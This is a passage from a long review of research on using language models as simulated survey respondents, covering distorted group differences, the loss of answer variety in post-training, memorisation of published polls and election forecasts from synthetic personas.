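Mixed results are normal in this field. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well models represent demographic groups, and only 29% came to positive conclusions. But exaggerating a gap between groups and compressing it are opposite errors, and a pollster who wanted to correct a simulated gap would need to know which error the model had made.

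The choice of models doesn't explain much of the conflict. Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, and so did Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that larger models reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the Pew differences than smaller ones from the same family, but even the best of their models, including three commercial ones, reproduced only about 60%.

The amount of information about each person explains even less. Pew's twins exaggerated differences even though, according to Wang and colleagues, they had both a demographic profile and earlier answers, like the respondents in the Wang study. When Wang and colleagues gave models only the profile, the models reproduced 40% of the differences in the Pew panel, compared with 42% when they also had eight earlier answers. Naming the trait that defines the groups does matter. When the profile left out religion and four other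 facts, the typical model reproduced 13% of religious differences, down from 23%.

The topic clearly affects whether models shrink or exaggerate differences between groups. Ratto found both effects with the same three models, which erased differences in people's reports of access to services, for instance, but sharpened some differences by education, sex and race. In da Silva and colleagues' tests of unmodified models, the variation between groups was too small in 43 of 52 cases and too large in nine. It was always too small for happiness and political ideology, and the nine cases where it was too large all concerned religious attendance or trust. In eight of those nine, the models' answers barely reflected which groups were alike, so most of the extra variation was between the wrong groups.

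The result also depends on how researchers measure the difference between groups. Suppose two groups answer a question on a ten-point scale, with averages of 4 and 6 and a standard deviation of 2.5 within each group. Suppose also that a model always answers 5 for one group and 6 for the other.

| Measure | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the average answers | 2 | 1 |
| Variation explained by group (η²) | 14% | 100% |
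| Gap in the share answering 6 or more | about 30 points | 100 points |

The same answers halve the gap between the averages but more than triple the gap in the shares. This would look like extreme stereotyping in a study that reported only η², and like compression in one that reported only averages. Chen and colleagues' η² results could therefore partly reflect a lack of variation within groups, rather than larger gaps between them.

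The studies also looked for different errors. Wang and colleagues selected pairs of groups that really differ, so their main result would not reflect differences that a model invented between similar groups. Chen and colleagues counted invented differences and found them in up to 41% of cases on the World Values Survey.

The exaggeration may also come partly from how researchers collect answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 45% for one group and 55% for another. The gap is 10 points if a researcher reads the probabilities or samples answers at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it is about 20 points, and under greedy decoding it is 100. da Silva and colleagues found that how much the groups differed depended partly on whether they read probabilities or sampled full answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues still found exaggeration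 when they asked models for percentages instead of single answers.

Both errors could arise because models give each group's most common answer too often. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another say "yes". A model that always gives the majority answer turns a gap of 20 points into one of 100. If the real shares are 60% and 80%, the same model says "yes" for both groups and the gap disappears. Models should therefore tend to exaggerate differences on questions where groups have opposite majorities, as Democrats and Republicans often do, and compress them where the majority in every group gives the same answer. The results for happiness fit this explanation, since most people in most countries say they are happy.

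This is still a hypothesis, but researchers could check it with existing data by sorting questions by whether the groups' majorities differ. The hypothesis would not explain the reversed results for Catholics and atheists, which suggest that the models learned a wrong association, perhaps because outsiders wrote much of what the corpus contains about a religious group. A persona prompt elicits whatever the corpus associates with a label, and the people the label describes may have written only a small part of that.

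### Where persona prompts help

Persona prompts are more useful when a researcher already has a poll of the whole population and wants to estimate how groups within it differ. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures an estimate's accuracy by the number of real group members a pollster would have to interview to do equally well. For party groups in new polls, using the overall result for every group was as accurate as interviewing 11 group members. That isn't very accurate, since a random sample of 11 people has a standard error of about 15 points.

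GPT and Claude models were worth 8 to 35 respondents when they had to estimate a group's answers without help. They did much better when the researchers took only the difference between groups from the model and the level from the poll:

estimate for a group = real overall result + (model's answer for the group − model's answer for everyone)

This raised the value to between 16 and 99 respondents. The formula removes the shift b in the earlier algebra, so a model has an advantage as long as it gets the direction of the gap right and predicts less than twice its actual size. Putting the overall result in the prompt raised the value further, to between 24 and 128 respondents, and 128 respondents would give a standard error of about 4 points. The three smallest open models gained nothing from seeing the overall result, and their estimates were worth less than that result unchanged.

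These results don't contradict Ratto's, because Ratto's models had to estimate the level as well as the differences. The party groups were also a favourable case, because text about American politics constantly links opinions to parties, and much less text links them to, say, employment status. GPT-3 had already done well on party differences in Jiang and colleagues' test.

Simulated samples also tend to do well on questions that pollsters ask all the time. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a system called THESEUS for Verasight. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. A model is most likely to have read the answers to the familiar questions. Increasing the number of simulated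 people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, since a larger sample doesn't correct a model's bias.

The strongest practical argument for trying a simulation first is its low cost. Lam and colleagues generated 60,360 completed questionnaires for $301.80, so one for each of their 2,012 respondents would have cost about $10. They put all the questions into a single request, whereas most researchers split them across many. This took 3 seconds per questionnaire instead of 20, cost half as much, and produced answers at least as close to the human survey. The answers still varied too little and had the wrong links between opinions. Chen and colleagues found that another cheap change, asking for the percentage of people who would choose each option, produced distributions much closer to the human ones than those built from single answers.

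A research team can run a $10 pilot with simulated respondents before paying for a real survey, and the pilot can be useful even if its percentages are wrong. Shor and colleagues list testing new questions and developing sets of related questions among the possible uses. Simulated answers may show that a question has two meanings or lacks an obvious answer option, and the team can also use them to check that its analysis software works.

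A simulated pilot is much less reliable for choosing between two wordings of a question, because models also react to details that carry no meaning. Shor and colleagues found that listing the same facts about a persona in a different order could change the overall result by ten points or more. If support for a policy rises by eight points under the new wording, the simulation alone can't show whether real people would respond the same way.

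## Why do generated answers vary less than people's?

Simulated samples tend to repeat each group's most common answer, and a model can do this even when the prompt gives the exact probability of each answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. They sent the request 200 times at a temperature of 1 and got A every time. When they asked the model to state the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%.

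GPT-4o was responding to the instruction, because when the team swapped the two percentages, all 200 answers were B. In another test, they told it to choose 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It avoided 2, 3 and 4, but it also never chose 5. Any single answer can avoid the banned numbers, but an even split between 1 and 5 takes many answers. Each reply is acceptable on its own, so checking replies one at a time can't detect the problem.

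People are not good at randomising either. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, notes that in laboratory games that call for random choices, individual players often depart from the right mixture even though the totals come close to it. Survey respondents don't need to randomise, because different people hold different views. A silicon sample does need some randomness in each answer, because a persona with half a dozen traits fits thousands of people who disagree with each other. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a persona and a Pew survey question, 50 times each. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of the combinations, and more than 90% of the time for another 23.

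### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

The team also measured the gap between GPT-4o's scores for the two options before the software drew one, using nats, the units of the natural logarithm. At a temperature of 1, a gap of one nat makes the higher-scoring option about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With no percentages in the prompt, A scored 6.5 nats higher than B. When the team asked for B 30% of the time, the gap grew to 14.75 nats, making B even less likely.

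With a gap of 14 nats, the ratio of the two probabilities at temperature T is

p(A) / p(B) = exp(14 / T)

At a temperature of 1, A is 1.2 million times as likely as B. The temperature that would restore the 70/30 split is

T = 14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 14 / 0.847 ≈ 16.5

The interface allows a maximum of 2, at which B would still appear only about once in 1,100 answers.

Removing the limit would not solve the problem, because temperature applies to the whole vocabulary. A token 30 nats behind A has practically no chance at a temperature of 1, but at 16.5 it is 16% as likely as A. If 100,000 tokens were that far behind, nearly every reply would be nonsense. The right temperature also depends on the question. By the same calculation, it is about 7 for one of the team's three-option targets and about 56 for one of the five-option targets. A researcher would have to know the correct distribution before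 choosing the temperature. On 13 real survey questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the average total-variation distance from the human answers only from 0.479 to 0.463.

Reasoning in steps didn't help GPT-4o much either. In one version of the 70/30 task, it had to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose its answer. It applied the rule correctly every time, but all its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

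### Where in training the variety disappears

Base models follow a stated distribution more closely than the assistants built from them. Jang and colleagues compared three pairs of small models on five simple targets, such as a fair coin. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the assistant for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. Even a perfect sampler would have averaged about 0.04, because 200 random draws rarely match a target exactly.

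The developers of OLMo-2, an open model, published a copy after each stage of its training, which lets researchers see when the distance grew.

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

Further training does not always have this effect. To make one of their base models better at programming, Qwen's developers continued training it on trillions of tokens of text that contained no instructions. The resulting model's distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model and 0.540 for the assistant.

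The most convincing experiment changed only the models' parameters. The team calculated the difference between a base model's parameters and those of its post-trained version, then added a fraction α of that difference to the base model:

θ = θ_base + α (θ_tuned − θ_base)

As α rose from 0 to 1, the distance rose from 0.236 to 0.317 for OLMo-2 (the version trained on example answers) and from 0.198 to 0.459 for Qwen. At α = 1.25, which exaggerates the effect of post-training, it reached 0.410 for OLMo-2 and 0.519 for Qwen. The prompt was the same throughout, whereas in the simpler comparisons base models saw three worked examples and assistants saw none, which could have explained part of the gap. A separate study of number choices, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), found a change in the same direction in all 15 usable pairs of base models and assistants.

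The stage that removes the most variety seems to depend on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied several versions of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

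| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model's example answers came from only two other models, while the ordinary assistant's came from a wider range of sources. The narrower examples may explain why the reasoning model initially lost more variety. But the two models are not independent tests of the data, because the ordinary assistant was trained from the reasoning model as it was after the first stage. Its examples restored some of the variety that the earlier ones had removed.

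Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On one set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the narrowing to less variety among correct solutions, and the rest to fewer incorrect ones. But removing mistakes doesn't justify losing variety in opinions. On a set of prompts about contested values, the reasoning model's first stage removed 78% of the variety.

### Rare sentences in base models

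Base models don't sample reliably either. In Jang and colleagues' tests, every base model was far from both five-option targets. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, found a more general error with rare text.

The true probability of an English sentence is unknown, so researchers made an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on sentences from this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones. The new models gave too little probability to well-formed sentences that they had not seen in training, especially the rarest ones. Much of the missing probability went to garbled sentences rather than common ones. Increasing the training set from 1 million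 sentences to 30 million reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off.

Both kinds of model can therefore under-represent an unusual opinion. A base model assigns some of the opinion's probability to nonsense, while a post-trained model shifts it to the most common answer. Top-p sampling removes much of the nonsense, but it can also remove rare opinions. LeBrun and colleagues' models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the error may be quite different in a large base model.

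### Why post-training narrows the answers

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions of answers in its training text, but post-training usually rewards it for giving a good answer. Suppose that 60% of raters would answer "yes" to a question and 40% "no", and that a model gets one point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen rater. A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while a model that always answers "yes" gets 0.6. The second model gets more reward, even though the first would have a lower pretraining loss.

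Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers even when several are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a formula for how the relative probability of two answers, i and j, changes during idealised training:

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is an answer's current probability, and a is its reward minus the model's average reward. Suppose answers A and B both earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0, and that the model gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both A and B. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is positive, so A becomes more likely relative to B even though both earn the same reward. An answer that is already common gets more reinforcement because the model produces it more often.

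Sinha and colleagues argue that this makes collapse inevitable even with equal rewards, which goes slightly too far. If every possible answer earned the same reward, *a* would be zero for all of them and their proportions would not change. In practice, a model can nearly always produce something worse, so the more common of two good answers will usually become even more common.

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the penalty preserves some variety but lowers accuracy on the training tasks.

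Even with this penalty, the raters' taste can narrow the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters prefer typical text because people tend to like what is familiar and easy to read. They write the reward for an answer as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in a public set of ratings, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

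If training maximises this reward minus the penalty, then among equally good answers the new probabilities are proportional to

(probability in the base model)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/γ. For example, if α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6.7 and a base model's 60/40 split becomes 94/6. The same kind of sharpening helped the chess models play better than the people they learned from, but here it nearly eliminates a view that 40% of the text supports.

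Typicality can't be the whole explanation. Raters may prefer probable text partly because it is clearer, and matching the pairs on correctness doesn't rule this out. Much of the variety also disappears before training uses anyone's preferences. Mistral's developers say they trained their assistant on example answers without reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet its distance from the targets was more than twice the base model's. Examples can make a model's answers less varied without any reward if most of the examples are similar, as the text from Olmo 3's two teacher models may have been.

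### Asking for the whole distribution

Zhang and colleagues suggest a remedy called verbalised sampling, which needs no training. The prompt asks for several answers instead of one, with the probability of each. If post-training has made a model give the most typical reply to any request, its reply to a request for a distribution of answers should be a plausible distribution. They tested this on poems with a post-trained version of Llama. After the model was trained on preferences, ordinary prompts produced 24% of the base model's variety, and verbalised sampling produced 67%.

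The probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers in a list produced at least as many different answers. GPT-4o could also produce a list of 20 answers in nearly the right proportions, but the order was almost the same in every list, so it was following a pattern with the right totals rather than making 20 independent choices.

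Describing a 70/30 distribution is easy when the prompt contains both numbers. A survey question is a better test because the model has to supply the percentages. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare three methods on 100 Pew questions with five-point scales.

| Method | Requests per question | Average distance from Pew's results |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from each of 100 personas | 100 | 0.46 |
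| The same, with varied wording and option order | 100 | 0.36 |
| One request for the whole distribution | 1 | 0.22 |

Poorly chosen personas don't explain the first result. When the team based the personas on people who had answered each question, the distance was 0.48. Even on the 25 questions where asking for the distribution did worst, its distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas. A distance of 0.22 is still large, though, and some of the good descriptions may be memorised polls.

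When a language model is asked to describe a distribution, its answer can accurately reflect the corpus but misrepresent people. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with their probabilities, and the probabilities it gave were close to how often each state's name appears in a large web corpus, which differs from the state's share of the population.

### When each persona needs its own answer

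Some simulations need individual answers, for example when the simulated people go on to talk to each other. For these, the team used 36 combinations of option order, question wording and persona position in the prompt. This produced the 21% reduction in the table, from 0.46 to 0.36. Varying only spaces, punctuation and opening words had little effect.

When a sample contains mostly one answer, almost any extra variation will bring it closer to the human results, so a closer match alone doesn't show that the new variation is realistic. The team therefore checked the differences between Democratic and Republican personas on 25 questions. The simulated difference had the right direction on 19 of them (76%), compared with 16 (64%) before, which is an encouraging but small improvement.

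Changing the order of options can also make a model's answers look more varied than they are. In one of Foster's games, the payoffs gave players no reason to prefer either action. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the action listed first in the prompt in at least 348 of 360 replies. Because Foster listed each action first equally often, the totals were close to 50/50, which was also the correct mixture. The models had hardly randomised at all, and the same preference for the first option would have given the wrong result on a survey question with a true split of 80/20.

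A safer method is to ask the model for a distribution for each persona and let an ordinary program draw the answer from it. When Jang and colleagues did this with their simple targets, the average distance was 0.03. The answers then vary as much as the distribution does, but the distribution may still be wrong.

### When the two kinds of answer disagree

A model can also favour one answer when it describes a group and another when it speaks as a member of that group. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three open-weight models World Values Survey questions about people in 66 countries and regions. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest percentage in the model's description was not the one the model was most likely to give when it had to choose.

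Neither method was clearly better at finding the most common human answer. On a scale that gives partial credit for near misses, the single answers scored 0.80, 0.81 and 0.75 for the three models, and the descriptions scored 0.81, 0.79 and 0.77. The descriptions were more accurate overall because they spread the percentages more realistically, though they tended to spread them too widely. On three sets of opinion questions, Liu and colleagues measured spread on a scale from 0, where everyone gives the same answer, to 1, where all options are equally common. The human answers averaged 0.75, the descriptions 0.85 and the probabilities of single answers 0.32.

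Like the random answers on OpinionQA, flat descriptions look most accurate for evenly divided populations. When the prompt named no country, the descriptions from a version of Olmo 3 matched opinion in Mongolia more closely than opinion in 64 of the other 65 places, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers to these questions were spread almost evenly.

Liu and colleagues propose averaging the two distributions, with weights that usually keep the model's own top answer first. Across six models, this raised the share of questions on which the top answers agreed from 71.6% to 95.6%. The spread became almost exactly right, at 0.73, but the distance from the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. Generated answers can therefore vary by the right amount and still be distributed differently from people's. The average is useful for studying how a model behaves when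 people use it, but a pollster would do better with the description alone.

### Newer models and training for variety

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the models in these experiments are small. Jang and colleagues repeated some of their tests on newer assistants, including those in the table. The last two columns give the average distance from five simple targets.

| Model | Favourite "random" number from 1 to 100 | One answer at a time | A list of 20 answers |
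|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 (78% of replies) | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 (11%) | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 (100%) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 (91%) | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 (33%) | 0.39 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, so post-training doesn't have to narrow a model as much as it narrowed GPT-4o. But GPT-5.4 was still far from accurate when it gave one answer at a time.

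Foster's tests from November 2026 show that the problem persists in the smaller models of the current generation, even when they reason before answering. Foster asked the models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities between 1% and 99%. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. Perfect randomising would have produced about 166 such replies. Showing the models their earlier choices did not solve the problem, but giving them a tool that returned random numbers nearly did: they then chose the less likely letter 179, 178 and 168 times. Foster did not test the largest models of late 2026, which may do better.

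Outside randomness can also help without such a tool. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), models accepted or rejected proposed coin flips instead of producing their own, which reduced the bias in all four models tested.

A more lasting solution is to reward variety during training. Giving every answer in a group the same score for the group's overall accuracy doesn't work, because common methods learn only from differences between the scores. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, instead score each answer by how rare it is among the others:

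reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers in the group)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of 64 answers contains 63 As and one B. For each A, 62 of the other 63 answers are also A, so its reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.98) = −0.57. The B matches none of the others, so its reward is 2 × (0.30 − 0) = 0.6, and training makes B more likely.

Arabi and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen model that had the opposite problem on one task. Told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Training reduced this to 4.1% and improved the model's results on kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers can vary too much as well as too little, and that enough fine-tuning on data from the target distribution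 reduces both problems.

The reward works poorly for models whose answers vary as little as GPT-4o's. If all 64 answers in a group are A, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that group. With a gap of 14 nats between A and B, a B would appear in about one in 19,000 groups, so training would have to begin with questions on which the model still gives more than one answer.

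## Do accurate predictions of opinion come from memory of published polls?

In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o described Americans' answers to 100 Pew questions much more accurately than it reproduced them by answering as one persona at a time. But Pew publishes its results and news sites repeat them, so GPT-4o's training text may have included some of the answers.

Memorisation, interpolation and extrapolation can all produce a plausible percentage, so a test on published polls can't distinguish memorisation from the other two. Suppose a pollster found 60% support for legalising cannabis in 2018 and 68% in 2022. A model that gives 68% for 2022 may have memorised the result. If it gives 64% for 2020, when nobody ran the poll, it may have interpolated between the two results, which takes only simple arithmetic. To predict support for a cannabis tax first proposed after its training text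 ends, the model has to extrapolate from what it has learned about people.

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini how 20 groups of Americans had answered 84 questions in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 people. The results came out in March 2023 and the model's training text runs to October 2023, so the text could include them. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the text included figures for such specific groups, but acknowledge that they can't check because OpenAI has not disclosed the training text.

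Remembering only a poll's overall result may help a model estimate the results for particular groups. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, models mostly estimated groups far better when the prompt gave the result for everyone.

### Old surveys and new polls

The same study compares 16 models on 961 questions from published surveys and 250 questions from polls that began after the models' training. It calculates the number of respondents that a model's estimates are worth as

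worth = V / G

G is the model's average squared error, summed over the answer options. V is the average variance of one person's answer. For a single question, this variance is the sum of θ(1 − θ) over the options, where θ is an option's true share, so a 60/40 question has a V of 0.48. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, so a model with a squared error of 0.0048 on 60/40 questions is about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people.

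The new polls ran between 1 October and 6 November 2026. The models had no web search, and the latest self-reported training cutoff among the GPT and Claude models was June 2026. The table shows the results for five models on American questions.

| Model | General Social Survey (21 questions) | Older Pew surveys (160) | New US polls (149) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 345 | 79 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 40 | 36 |
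| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 30 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 38 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19 | 12 | 11 |

Fable's score on the General Social Survey is very different from the rest. The researchers suspect memorisation, which is plausible because the survey is widely cited. For an evenly split question, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points with a sample of 345 people and 6.8 with a sample of 54.

A short calculation shows how much memorisation it would take. If a model recalls a share c of the answers exactly and makes its usual errors on the rest, its squared error shrinks by a factor of 1 − c, so

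measured worth = true worth / (1 − c)

Fable would have had to recall 84% of the answers, or about 18 of the 21, to raise its score from 54 to 345, and 32% of the answers to the Pew questions to raise it from 54 to 79. Both figures assume the old questions were otherwise as hard as the new ones, which may not be true. A set of 21 questions is also small enough for luck to matter. The hardest tenth of all 961 questions produced half of Fable's squared error, so a small set with few hard questions would give it a high score without any recall.

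By contrast, the OpenAI models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better on the new American polls than on the older Pew surveys. Their accuracy should have dropped if it had come mainly from recalling published results, so they seem to have some real ability to estimate opinion. That ability is modest, since a sample of 44 respondents has a standard error of 7.5 points.

The researchers took the cutoff dates from the models' own replies, which could be wrong. A later check makes a leak less likely. After settling on their method, they tested the models on two weekly Economist/YouGov reports from 9 to 16 November. The best model's predictions were worth 33 respondents, compared with 31 on the same pollster's earlier reports.

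A new poll can also repeat old questions, and a model that has memorised the president's approval rating from the spring can make a good guess at the autumn rating. In the earlier weekly reports, the best model was worth 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one report, such as regular tracking questions, but only 28 on questions that appeared once.

A model that had read a recent poll and repeated it would appear to predict opinion very accurately. For 44 repeated questions, the previous result, typically 12 days old, was as accurate as a survey of 286 people. The models' unaided estimates were as accurate as surveys of 18 to 86 people, and combining one with the previous result improved on the previous result alone by at most 1%.

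Agreement between models doesn't rule out shared memory or shared mistakes. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. The researchers think this is because the models draw on largely the same public record.

### Fourteen Senate races

An election is a stricter test because the result does not exist yet when the forecast is made. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* applies this test to 14 competitive races for the US Senate. The company started with a table of 21 million types of voter, weighted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. It drew 1,000 personas per state from this table and used GPT-6 Sol to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. It fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day and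 compared them with polling averages from the same date.

The table shows errors in the margin between the two parties, in percentage points, measured against preliminary results. The third row is calculated from the first two, using the fact that the square of the root-mean-square error equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around it.

| | Personas | Polling averages |
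|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error after removing the lean | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls did better on every measure, but not by much, and a difference of one correctly predicted winner is too small to be meaningful. About two thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the lean. The 14 races took place on the same day in the same national mood, so the lean is closer to one observation than to 14.

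The result is arguably respectable for a model whose training data probably included little about the campaign. The GPT models in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, including GPT-6 Sol, had self-reported training cutoffs between June 2024 and August 2025, and the pollsters questioned voters in autumn 2026. GPT-6 Sol also wasn't OpenAI's strongest model in that study, as it was worth 26 respondents on the new polls and GPT-6 Astra was worth 35.

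However, the personas already contained much of the information needed for the prediction. Verasight had matched them to the 2024 result, so assuming that everyone would vote for the same party again would have separated the safer Republican states from the safer Democratic ones. That assumption would also have overestimated Republican support if voters had since moved towards the Democrats. The best way to measure what GPT-6 Sol added would be to compare its predictions with a forecast that used the same 2024 data without a language model.

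Verasight also compared the personas with a large voter survey by CNN. The personas got the direction of most differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made the differences too small. Smith found that Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated such differences. The personas' errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A model can't infer these people's votes from a party label or a previous vote, so predicting them requires knowledge of how opinion is changing.

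Verasight sells human surveys, so it isn't neutral. It fixed its forecasts in advance, so it couldn't adjust them to the result. But it chose the model and the method, and another team might have built a better simulation.

An academic team made the opposite error in *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), which simulated voters in the 2026 elections to the House of Representatives. The team gave each persona a biography and memories of important events, and gave some of them news to read. The simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average.

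That comparison is with other polls, not with the election result. If the House polls underestimated the Democrats by as much as the Senate polls did, the true lead was about 12.5 points and the simulation still overestimated it by six points. Jonaitis and colleagues found that, compared with personas that had only demographic traits, the richer personas moved the estimate in the right direction but too far. One simulation leaned Republican and the other Democratic, so pollsters have no standard correction to apply to the next one.

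### Training on survey answers

Researchers can also teach a model to predict opinion by fine-tuning it on polls. For *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SubPOP, with 3,229 Pew questions for training and 133 General Social Survey questions for testing. For each training question, the prompt named one of 22 groups, and the model learned to match that group's distribution of answers. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. Like pretraining, this trained the model to reproduce the proportions in its data, but the data came from survey respondents rather than people who write online.

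The team tested the models on the General Social Survey and on OpinionQA, which contains Pew surveys the team had left out of the training set. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the human answers. On OpinionQA, giving every option an equal share produced a distance of 0.178, and a second human sample would have produced 0.031. Fine-tuning reduced the distance from 0.173 to 0.106 for Llama 2 7B, a small model, and from 0.138 to 0.094 for the much larger Llama 3 70B. The team's headline claim is a reduction of up to 46%, but the averages printed in the paper show reductions of 32% to 42%, depending on the model and survey.

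The test questions were not used in fine-tuning, but they were fairly similar to the training questions. OpinionQA covers some subjects that were missing from the training set, but its questions come from the same Pew panel. The General Social Survey is run by another organisation and has different respondents and wording. Both contain multiple-choice questions for Americans about social issues, so a model can often interpolate from similar questions in the training set. Fine-tuning also closed about 45% of the gap to a human sample for age groups that it had not covered, but people in those age groups also belong to the educational and political groups that the training data did include.

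Suh and colleagues can't rule out memory either, because the answers to the test questions were already public when they trained the models. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B did barely better than a guess that gives every answer an equal share, so it couldn't reproduce the poll results when prompted. It may still have stored some of them, and fine-tuning could have taught it to use them. A test on polls that began after the base model's release would settle this.

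Part of the improvement may also come from learning what survey results usually look like, such as how rarely people refuse to answer. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, averaging the real answers to other questions with the same options was worth 8 respondents. Giving every option an equal share was worth 4, and none of the five open models was worth more than 7.5. SubPOP's models also got about three quarters of their improvement from a quarter of the training questions, as one would expect if much of what they learned was general.

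But the models did learn something about how groups differ. The team named one level of education in the prompt and compared the output with the answers of people at another level. The mismatch grew as the levels got further apart, as it does among real people. The base model didn't show this pattern.

### Predicting a person's other answers

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, removed most of the advantage a model gets from having read a poll by including the poll's overall results in the prompt. They used a survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. For each respondent, a model without fine-tuning received five demographic facts and the answers to 28 questions, and predicted the answers to 14 others.

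Despite the name, all the questions came from one survey, and each of the 14 was closely related to at least one of the 28. For example, to predict how much somebody cared about the presidential election, a model was given whether they had voted and how much attention they had paid to the campaign. This is interpolation within a person's views rather than prediction of their views on an unrelated subject.

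The best of three open-weight models predicted 52.1% of the answers correctly. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 46.6%. A random forest, an ordinary statistical method, scored 58.3% after training on the real answers of about 960 other respondents. The model had access to the overall results, so it is fairer to measure its improvement from the score for the most common answer. That improvement was just under half of the random forest's. Ku and colleagues say the model reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy, which is measured from zero.

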